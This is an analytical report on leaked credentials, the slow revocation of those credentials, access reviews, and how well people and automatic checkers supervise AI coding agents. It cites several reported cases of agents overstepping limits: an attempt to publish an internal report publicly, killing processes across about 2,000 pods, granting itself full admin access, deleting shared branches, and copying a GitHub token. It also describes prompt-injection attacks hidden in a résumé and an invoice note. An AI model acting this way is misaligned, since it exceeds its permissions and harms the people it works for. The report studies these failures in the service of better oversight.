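GitGuardian scans the code that programmers publish on GitHub for keys, passwords and certificates left in it. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, up 34% from the year before and the largest annual increase the company has recorded.

Over the same year, the number of public commits (saved changes to code) rose by 43% to 1.94 billion, and active developers rose by 33%. The number of secrets per commit therefore fell by about 6% (1.34 ÷ 1.43 = 0.94). Leaks seem to have increased because programmers published much more code, not because they became more careless. GitHub's automatic blocking of some recognisable secrets did not offset the extra volume.

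Leaked secrets for AI services grew faster than leaked secrets overall, by 81% to about 1.28 million, but made up only about 4% of the total and 8% of the increase. Some of their growth may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services. However, it reprocessed its older data with a new filter for false alarms, which makes the overall comparison between years fairer.

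AI tools also help write code that leaks secrets. Commits made with Claude Code contained 31 secrets per thousand in August 2025, about 2.4 times the rate for people working without it. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per thousand, about the same as for people working without it. But the number of Claude Code commits had risen from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so the lower rate still implies about 28,000 secrets that month.

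Connecting an agent to its tools creates another place for secrets to leak. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and data, and 2,117 of them worked when tested. Popular setup guides show users how to put a key directly into such a file, and users who do this expose the key if they publish the project.

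### The same secrets, years later

GitGuardian also retests secrets it had confirmed as valid to see whether they still work. This is a stronger design than comparing breaches from year to year, because a change in contributors or customers cannot affect the result. The retests cover only secrets that a program can test, which excludes many passwords and private keys. GitGuardian reports the results by the year in which it found each secret.

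| Year of leak | Time since the leak | Still valid in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 to 4 years | 64% |
| 2023 | 2 to 3 years | 66% |
| 2024 | 1 to 2 years | 70% |
| 2025 | Up to 1 year | 77% |

Most of the leaked secrets that stopped working seem to have done so soon after the leak. Of the secrets leaked in 2025, 23% no longer worked by January 2026, about six months after the leak on average. Of those leaked in 2022, only 36% had stopped working after more than three years. Owners who don't act soon after a leak seem unlikely to act later.

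Repeated tests of the 2022 secrets show that later progress is slow. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% a year later, so about one in twelve of the surviving secrets stopped working during the year. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years for half of the rest to stop working. The 2023 secrets are slightly more encouraging, as 66% still work, compared with nearly 70% of the 2022 secrets at the same age. The difference is small, and the mix of secrets may have changed between the two years.

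Owners may have revoked even fewer secrets than the table suggests, because a key can also stop working when it expires, its owner closes the account or the provider cancels it. Owners therefore revoked at most the 36% of 2022 secrets that no longer work.

### Why owners leave the keys alone

Some owners may not know that their secret has leaked. When GitGuardian detects a secret in a commit, it emails whoever made the commit, free of charge. It sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025. But the recipient may ignore the email, or may have left the company that owns the secret.

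An owner who knows that a secret has leaked must still replace every copy. GitGuardian found that each working secret on machines infected by the Shai-Hulud worm appeared in about eight places, and missing one can break a program. Many teams leave the leaked secret in place because doing so causes no immediate trouble.

Some companies hide a leaked secret without revoking it. GitGuardian found thousands of code servers and software registries that companies had exposed to the internet by mistake. About 18% of the registries went offline within weeks, but some of the credentials exposed in them continued to work.

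In a joint study, GitGuardian and Google matched a million leaked private keys against public records of website certificates and found 2,600 certificates that were still valid in September 2025. An attacker with such a key could impersonate the website. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations, including several of the largest US companies, and fewer than 10% replied. It then told the certificate authorities, and all the affected certificates were revoked. Some organisations may have acted without replying, but the certificate authorities could revoke certificates without waiting for the owners, much as Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens centrally.

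Verizon has evidence that the time a fix takes also depends on the kind of decision involved. One of its partners tracked security problems in the cloud systems of other companies' suppliers. Half of the problems with second login checks were resolved within about a month, but it took almost eight months to resolve half of those with weak passwords and excessive permissions. Anyone can see whether a login check is switched on, but a reviewer has to understand what a program does to know which of its permissions are excessive. Verizon says informed decisions about permissions are almost impossible in the time businesses normally allow.

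Verizon's data on software flaws show that people can work faster and still fall behind. Across a roughly constant number of organisations, it tracked flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The number of instances rose from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025. The organisations fixed about 343 million within four weeks, up from 216 million a year earlier, but the number still open after four weeks rose from about 80 million to 184 million. Someone who saw only the number of completed repairs would think these organisations were doing better. Patching a flaw is different from revoking a key, and software can do much of the patching automatically.

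### How 94 days can fit with four years

The 2025 edition of Verizon's report gave a median of 94 days for fixing secrets leaked on GitHub. This looks incompatible with GitGuardian's finding that 70% of leaked secrets from 2024 still worked in January 2026, when all of them were at least a year old. If half of all leaked secrets stopped working within 94 days, no more than half of those from 2024 could still have worked by then.

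Both figures can be right if the median covers only secrets that somebody eventually fixed. Suppose 100 keys leak and their owners revoke 30, 15 of them within 94 days. The median time to a fix is 94 days, but 70 keys still work. Leaving out the keys that still work makes the process look much faster than it is.

The two figures may also cover different people. A company that tracks its leaks will probably fix them sooner than a student who published a project and forgot about it, and GitGuardian's scans of public code include both. "Fixing" may mean different things too, since an engineer can delete a key from the code and close the ticket while the key still works. A security manager should therefore ask for both the median time to fix leaked keys and the share that are still valid after 30 or 90 days.

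### Whether the surviving keys protect anything

Many of the leaked keys that still work may be worthless. A student's key to an empty test database can stay valid for years without putting anyone at risk, and replacing it would waste the student's time. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets have little impact, for example because they open only a test environment.

If this estimate applied to the 2022 leaks, it would only slightly lower the share of secrets that still work. Suppose 10 of every 100 leaked secrets were worthless and nobody revoked those. Of the 90 that mattered, 54 would still work, or 60%. But GitGuardian's risk analysis uses data from its business customers, and public GitHub contains far more hobby projects, so the worthless share may be higher there. If half of the secrets were worthless and nobody revoked those, only 14 of the 50 that mattered would still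 work, or 28%. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in a low estimate of how many are harmless.

There is another reason to suspect that the leaked keys that still work are less valuable than the rest. An attacker who finds a working key to a cloud account may run up a large bill, which would prompt the owner to cancel the key. Valuable keys should therefore be cancelled sooner, and a growing proportion of the remaining keys should be of little use to attackers.

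Still, some valuable keys clearly stay exposed. The website certificates in the study with Google belonged to real organisations, most of which did not reply to a direct warning. After the Shai-Hulud attack, most of the leaked npm tokens still worked a week later. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in the public workspaces of people using OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant. One gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation, and another gave full control of a financial technology company's computing cluster. The objection is a good reason not to treat 64% as the share of dangerous keys that remain open, but it doesn't fully explain the slow revocation.

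### Whether harm has grown with the number of identities

Neither GitGuardian's nor Verizon's data connect leaked keys to breaches. GitGuardian can test whether a key works but does not know whether an attacker has used it, and Verizon often does not know where an attacker got a credential.

The long-term figures give only a rough test. In ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR Compromised*, David Hylender, a co-author of the DBIR, says that attackers used stolen credentials in about a third of breaches over the previous ten years. In the 2026 DBIR the share was 36%, little changed from the year before. The number of new secrets GitGuardian finds each year has grown about 2.5-fold since 2021. If breaches involving stolen credentials had grown as fast and all other breaches had stayed level, the share involving stolen credentials would have risen from a third to about 55%.

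This counts against a large, simple effect, but other kinds of breach have probably grown too, which would hold the share down. A rise in the misuse of machine credentials could also be too small to show in the overall share. Suppose one in ten breaches involving stolen credentials used a program's credential. If the number of breaches using a program's credential doubled and nothing else changed, the overall share would rise only from 36% to about 38%. Adding pretexting to the list of first steps changed Verizon's figure for credential abuse by three points, so a two-point rise could easily go unnoticed.

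The evidence that owners are slow to revoke leaked secrets is much better, because GitGuardian retested the same secrets and found most of them still working. As long as new secrets leak faster than owners revoke old ones, the number that a thief could use will keep growing. That is a good reason to revoke leaked secrets faster, but it is not evidence that a company with twice as many machine identities will suffer twice as many breaches.

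## Experiments on how well people review access and actions

The owner of a leaked key may not know there is anything to fix, but the reviewer in an access review has a list of every permission and must decide about each one. Researchers have measured how well people make these decisions and how well they judge the actions that AI agents propose. The advantage of these experiments over surveys and incident reports is that the researchers planted the mistakes, so they know how many of them people missed.

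### What an access review has to achieve

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) defines the task formally by comparing the permissions people hold with those they should hold under the organisation's security policy. A permission is excessive if someone holds it but should not, and missing if someone needs it but lacks it. A review can only take permissions away, so it can remove excessive ones but can also create missing ones by mistake.

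They judge a review by two measures. The first is the share of granted permissions that are excessive, which should fall. A reviewer could bring this share to zero by revoking everything, but then nobody could work, so they also measure balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of needed permissions that people hold and the share of unneeded permissions that they do not hold. A perfect review leaves no excessive permissions and does not lower balanced accuracy.

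Real reviews seem to fall far short of this. Baumer and colleagues asked ten experts in Germany, each with at least five years' experience, what share of permissions is excessive in medium and large organisations. The experts' estimates averaged 22.8%. Baumer and colleagues contrast this with an earlier case study at a European organisation with more than 15,000 employees, where reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they checked (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021, *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*).

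If the experts' estimate fits that organisation, 228 of every 1,000 permissions were excessive, and the reviewers revoked 12. Even if all 12 revocations were correct, the reviewers caught about one in twenty excessive permissions (12 ÷ 228 = 5.3%).

The 22.8% estimate may not fit the organisation. The researchers found their ten experts through personal and professional contacts, and nobody checked the estimate against the organisation's systems. The organisation also had to hold reviews regularly, so earlier ones may already have removed many excessive permissions. But for the reviewers to have caught even half of the excessive permissions, no more than 2.4% of all permissions could have been excessive, which is far below the estimate.

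Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, says reviewers may wrongly approve access because they face too many decisions, don't understand what a permission allows, or could hold up somebody's work by revoking it. Baumer and colleagues add that a manager who revokes a permission an employee needs gets a complaint and is solely to blame. If the manager instead approves an excessive permission, probably nobody notices, and everyone who approved it in earlier reviews shares the blame.

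Groll and colleagues also built software to find careless approvals. It trains a statistical model on each reviewer's past decisions. When a reviewer approves a permission and most of the other reviewers' models predict a refusal, the software flags the approval for a second look. This can pick out a reviewer who is less careful than the rest. It is less likely to help when all the reviewers approve nearly everything, because their models will then predict approval too.

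### A test of preselected answers

Baumer and colleagues then ran an experiment with 102 students, most of whom studied business informatics or IT security. Each student reviewed 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department, using a one-page description of what its teams did. Half of the permissions were excessive, and the page gave enough information to judge each one correctly. The software preselected "accept" for every permission for a third of the students, "reject" for another third, and nothing for the rest. All of the students could change any answer.

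| Preselected answer | Average time | Revoked (of 160) | Excessive permissions caught (of 80) | Needed permissions wrongly revoked (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | About 60 | About 8 |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 66.1 | About 59 | About 7 |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 77.2 | About 64 | About 13 |

The last two columns are calculated from each group's average number of revocations and average balanced accuracy. Preselecting "reject" made students revoke more, but about half of the extra revocations were mistakes. One student in that group left all 160 permissions rejected. Without that student, the group would have caught about 64 excessive permissions and wrongly revoked about 11 needed ones. The groups differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of revocations, but not in accuracy.

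Baumer and colleagues also recombined the answers to estimate how the students would have done if every preselected answer had been right, or every one wrong. The students would have caught about 64 of the 80 excessive permissions with entirely correct preselections, and about 59 with entirely wrong ones. Wrong preselections would therefore have done little harm, but even with correct ones the students would have left about a fifth of the excessive permissions in place.

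The students who started with nothing selected caught about 75% of the excessive permissions, compared with roughly 5% in the case study. But they had clear information, nobody would complain about a wrong revocation, and half of the permissions they reviewed were excessive. At the students' rates, a review of 1,000 real permissions, 228 of them excessive, would produce about 170 correct revocations and 75 wrong ones. Three in ten revocations would stop somebody from working. After one such review, a manager might well approve everything in the next.

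### Whether machine accounts are harder to judge

Both studies concerned employees' permissions. A program's permissions should be easier to review in some ways. A backup job does not change teams or cover for a colleague on holiday, so it probably doesn't need a permission it hasn't used for months. A reviewer may also have to explain a decision to the employee it affects, which isn't necessary with a program.

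But the students had a page that explained what each team did, and many service accounts have no comparable documentation. A manager who is unsure about an employee's permission can ask the employee, while a service account may have no owner left to ask. People also tend to notice more slowly when a service account wrongly loses access than when an employee does, since the employee calls the help desk.

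Machine accounts are therefore probably easier to judge in an organisation that records their owners, purposes and use. Few organisations in ManageEngine's survey had software that keeps such records, so most reviewers are likely to find these accounts harder to judge. An account used by an AI agent is harder still, because its past use is a poor guide to what access it will need.

### The test with 1,053 testers

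Approving an action looks simpler, because the reviewer considers one command at a time and can see what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. Claude Code can ask its user before it runs a command, or leave the decision to an automatic checker that blocks destructive or irreversible commands.

A research company hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one prompt. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it could not run anything dangerous. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

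Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If an organisation used both the checker and a person, and stopped every command that either refused, it would stop 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the checker would stop alone, and the other 110 would still get through.

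People add so little partly because they missed the same commands as the checker. The testers refused 15% of the commands the checker blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the checker's 116 misses instead of 6. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way when working with a checker, but they might be less careful if they trusted it to catch anything serious.

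Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

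Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default. The comparison also doesn't include a false alarm rate. A checker that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this test, so the 89% means little without the share of harmless commands it blocked. Anthropic reports that the checker blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, which suggests that it doesn't interrupt constantly, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

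The testers also had nothing to lose if a database was deleted, because they were working on someone else's project for a client they did not know. An engineer who has spent two years on a system would probably look harder at a command that deletes part of it, but would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the checker. Anthropic still advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense if experienced engineers know things about those systems that the checker does not. The test cannot show whether they do. It also covered only coding, so its results may not apply to an agent that pays invoices or answers customers.

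### What independent studies found

Several research groups that don't sell a checker have tested people who supervise agents. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report the result closest to Anthropic's. They gave 303 people realistic work to do with an AI agent, such as choosing the best candidate for a job, and secretly compromised the agent. In one kind of attack, a note hidden in a résumé steers the agent towards a particular candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Technical experts did worse than others in some tasks, apparently because they trusted the agent's procedure and did not check its output.

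Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they supervised a coding agent through six tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

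People without a software background did somewhat better on everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a simulated agent during a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. This may understate how well they did, because the seven included calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome and 30 of the 34 allowed. Without that call, the group blocked about 68%.

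In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested 80 volunteers on requests from an office agent. Half of the requests were harmful, and volunteers refused 45% of those when shown an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply that employees using the agent's standard display caught 13 of 24 wrong answers.

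| Study | What people checked | How much of it was harmful or wrong | Share of that caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coding agent's commands | One command per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | A hidden defect in a third of tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | An office agent's next action | 50% | 45% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, standard display | Finished answers | 50% | 54% |
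| Yan, approving every action | A personal agent's next action | 39% | 60% |

Like Anthropic, the independent studies found that people miss a large share of what they should stop, but most found detection rates much higher than 14%. The most likely reason is that harmful requests were common in those studies and participants knew their task was to judge them. Anthropic's testers and the participants in Li and colleagues' study were busy with other work and had no particular reason to expect trouble. Differences in difficulty must also contribute, since spotting a silent programming error is very different from spotting an unwanted purchase.

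Daily work resembles the low-detection studies more closely, because most of what an agent asks for is harmless. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw the ordinary prompt refused 45% of harmful requests and 8.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, if only 10 in 1,000 requests were harmful, people would stop four or five of them and mistakenly refuse about 82 harmless ones. Few people would keep refusing about 18 useful actions for each harmful one they stopped in daily work. Anthropic reports that its users refuse only 3% of all permission prompts.

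A result from Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that people relax quickly after seeing an agent fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one, so the effect needs a larger test, though it fits the decline that Anthropic saw over longer sessions.

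The students in Baumer and colleagues' access review judged their own performance quite accurately, but the programmers were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. The students had a page containing the correct answers, so they could tell when they were guessing, whereas someone who accepts plausible code has no similar way to tell. Managers should therefore not treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that an agent's work is sound.

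### Fewer items

Yan's experiment also tested whether sending people fewer prompts, so that they tire less, helps them block actions that go too far. For some participants, a language model automatically approved eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The harmful share of the prompts rose from 39% to 70%, yet these participants blocked 53.9% of the seven actions, slightly less than those who saw all 18. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no large improvement.

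Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result does not rule out a benefit in a working day with hundreds of prompts. Anthropic's figures give a rough upper limit on that benefit for people like its testers. If the testers had performed throughout each session as they did early on, they would have caught about 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%.

The results of the access-review experiment were similar. Students who took longer found the work more frustrating, but time and accuracy were unrelated across the whole group. However, the six students who finished in six minutes or less had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1%, worse than the 87.2% they would have achieved by changing nothing. An organisation could have somebody else check unusually fast reviews.

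### Better context

Hossain and colleagues got the largest improvement by changing what the reviewer sees. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is harmless, so the reviewer can't see the problem from the prompt.

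Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
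| The same facts, arranged to show the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display would show the reviewer that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this breaks the user's instructions. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it differently may have helped further, but Hossain and colleagues cannot be sure, because with 20 people per display the gap between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance. For violations that ran through several files or steps, the last two displays did equally well, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each.

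Reviewers took about twice as long with the better displays as with the short description, and they refused more harmless requests. Greater caution may explain some of the apparent gain, but not much of it, because approvals of harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points from the first display to the last, while approvals of harmless requests fell by only 6.

Ordinary prompts often lack this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and counts 31 in which an uninformative prompt played a part. These prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, although the script could contain anything.

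More information does not always help reviewers catch wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the requirements of each task, marked which ones the agent believed it had met, and linked each to the evidence. Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the comparison display to 77% with the new one. According to the published averages, reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and the improvement came entirely from two correct answers that they no longer rejected. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

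The list of requirements repeated the agent's mistakes, so if the agent wrongly counted a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick. Hossain and colleagues' display instead took its facts from a separate record of what the agent had done, and left the judgement to the reviewer. This difference may explain why their display helped people find errors while the list only reassured them, though the tasks also differed and the group of 12 was very small.

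*To authorize or not authorize* (2014) describes a screen for access reviews with more information about users, their jobs and the history of their permissions. In a trial with 340 participants, people were more efficient with this screen than with two commercial products in five of seven tasks. They were more accurate in one task and less accurate in another.

Feedback may be another useful kind of context. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of the first three tasks before the next three began. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could account for some of the rise, since the study had no comparison group without feedback. An employer could give similar feedback by planting harmless test requests among the real ones and telling reviewers afterwards which they missed.

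### Changed defaults

In the experiment with students, preselecting rejections in an access review led to more revocations, but the increase was modest and came with more mistakes. Preselecting rejections would be safest where a wrong revocation is easy to reverse, such as for a service account that an administrator can switch back on in a minute.

Rules that people set in advance are another kind of default. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. They blocked only 97 of 245 actions that went too far (39.6%), compared with 59.6% for people who were asked to approve each action. Yan had reason to expect that deciding calmly beforehand would protect people better. Some of the gap between the groups may reflect who took part, because Yan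 recruited additional people for the third group after random assignment had ended.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent made its request. When it did, they approved 133 of 199 actions that went beyond the task. It is not clear why they approved more than the people who had set no rules. Those who most disliked an action had often chosen "never" and so did not see the prompt, which meant that the people who answered it were more permissive. That explains only part of the difference, since the group as a whole also blocked less. Setting rules may also have made people feel already protected.

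The few firm rules worked as intended. Participants set only 16 "never" rules, and these blocked 31 actions without another prompt.

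## How people supervise agents in daily use

In Yan's experiment, people who could write rules for an agent mostly chose to have it ask them each time, but many people who use coding agents at work have told the agent to stop asking. The evidence for this comes mainly from usage records kept by the companies that make the agents. Unlike tests with paid volunteers, these records cover real projects, where someone who approves a deletion may lose their own file. However, nobody planted mistakes in these projects for people to catch, so the records show how often people approved an action but not how often they were wrong to.

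### Approved commands and rejected plans

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the share was 97%, and Anthropic concluded that many users were approving by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show that. Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, such as running a test or downloading common software. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and someone who approves 97% is too strict. The real share of harmful requests may be about that low. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Manual approval would have interrupted a person for 720 of them, and an automatic reviewer denied only 7 of those. OpenAI calls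 these numbers illustrative, and the reviewer makes mistakes, but a careful person would probably have approved nearly all of the 720 too.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is more surprising. Users who dislike prompts can avoid many of them by allowing commands in advance. The remaining prompts should therefore go to more careful users and concern less routine commands, and both changes should lower the approval rate. The rate may have risen because newer models propose fewer bad commands. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the two may also cover different groups of users.

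Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. This rate is better evidence of how people review than the 97% figure, because it shows that users of the same product are willing to refuse. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to change, which users have opinions about, whereas a permission prompt shows one technical step, often while the user is busy with something else. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, because the agent has not begun.

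Part of the gap between the rejection rates for plans and single commands is arithmetic, though. If a plan leads to 16 commands and the user has a 3% chance of rejecting each one, the chance of at least one rejection is 39% (1 − 0.97¹⁶), the same as the rate for plans. People may therefore be no stricter about a whole piece of work when they see it as a plan, but they read one request instead of 16. Many rejections must also be about design rather than danger, as when a user wants a simpler solution.

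### Standing permissions and disabled checks

The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw. Claude Code users can also write standing permissions, rules that let it run certain commands without asking them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

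Few of these rules are narrow. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter, such as Python. A rule allowing Python is broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files, read stored keys or send data to a stranger. If these percentages are shares of all active users, as seems likely, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule had allowed almost anything.

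Some users go further and turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled, and 62% of users had at some point disabled them or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues also found that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's own users allowed every command that begins with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards off.

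An engineer who runs an agent on an isolated machine with no valuable data or credentials risks little by disabling the prompts. Neither company separates such users from those whose agents can reach live systems. When an agent can reach live systems, a broad rule resembles an over-privileged service account, because the access remains after the task ends. An access review is unlikely to find the rule, because it is in a settings file and the agent often uses the employee's own login.

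### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with its automatic checker in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The threshold for serious harm was damage to live systems, such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the checker.

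Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the comparison could be quite different across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of sessions with the checker, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all sessions with the checker. The checker would then look slightly worse. Sessions with the checker may well be flagged more often, because the agent does more and works longer between interruptions.

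Users also chose their own mode at the time, and some choose according to risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto. He uses the checker for most work but verifies each step by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many engineers do this, manual sessions will contain more damage to live systems because more of them can reach those systems. This probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because it held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but careful users may pick manual approval for risky work of any kind.

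The grading also adds uncertainty, because the model had to infer from a transcript what a user wanted, and Anthropic doesn't say how often people agreed with the model's grades. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions either, so readers can't tell how much of the gap could be due to chance.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the checker prevents more harm, but better evidence that serious harm gets through in manual mode as people use it in practice, including with standing permissions. A person may have approved the harmful command in some of those sessions, while a standing permission may have allowed it without a prompt in others.

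### Three actions stopped inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff use the checker by default, and the company describes three actions the checker stopped. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions.

In another case, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together on a server cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the remaining case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

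The report case shows a limit of approving plans. A user might reasonably have approved a plan to save the report to the internal drive, but that plan would not have included the public site, because Claude turned to the site only after the upload failed. The billing case would have left a more lasting problem, because an identity would have had far more access than its task needed, and a later access review could easily have missed it.

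Anthropic chose these examples, and they don't show how many similar actions the checker let through. Its internal incident log includes cases that nobody stopped in time, such as agents deleting shared code branches after misreading an instruction and copying an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person had approved those commands.

### When people interrupt

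Someone who has stopped approving each action can still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for people who had used Claude Code around ten times.

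Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. This is plausible because new users who must approve each command have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. If their turns are longer, they may not interrupt more often per hour of work. The comparison between new and experienced users also partly reflects who keeps using the product, since people who distrust the agent may leave long before their 750th session.

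People most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed what they wanted (5%). None of these reasons is specifically about preventing damage, although a correction might do so. People seem to interrupt mostly because the work is going badly, so they have no such reason to interrupt an agent that quietly uses a powerful credential to finish the job faster.

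*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate of interruptions in an independent collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over time. In 45.7% of turns, about ten times as many, they pushed back after the agent had finished, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure.

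Short turns help explain this, since the median lasted about 20 seconds and there was rarely much to interrupt. Developers who volunteer to publish their sessions are early adopters and may be unusually attentive, and a language model classified the pushback. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that most supervision in these projects happens after the agent stops.

The two studies differ on how often Claude Code asks for clarification. Anthropic found that it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. Different tasks or classification methods could explain the difference. If the 3% figure is closer to ordinary use, people usually have to spot misunderstandings themselves.

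Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex. Among actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those in highly complex tasks. Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

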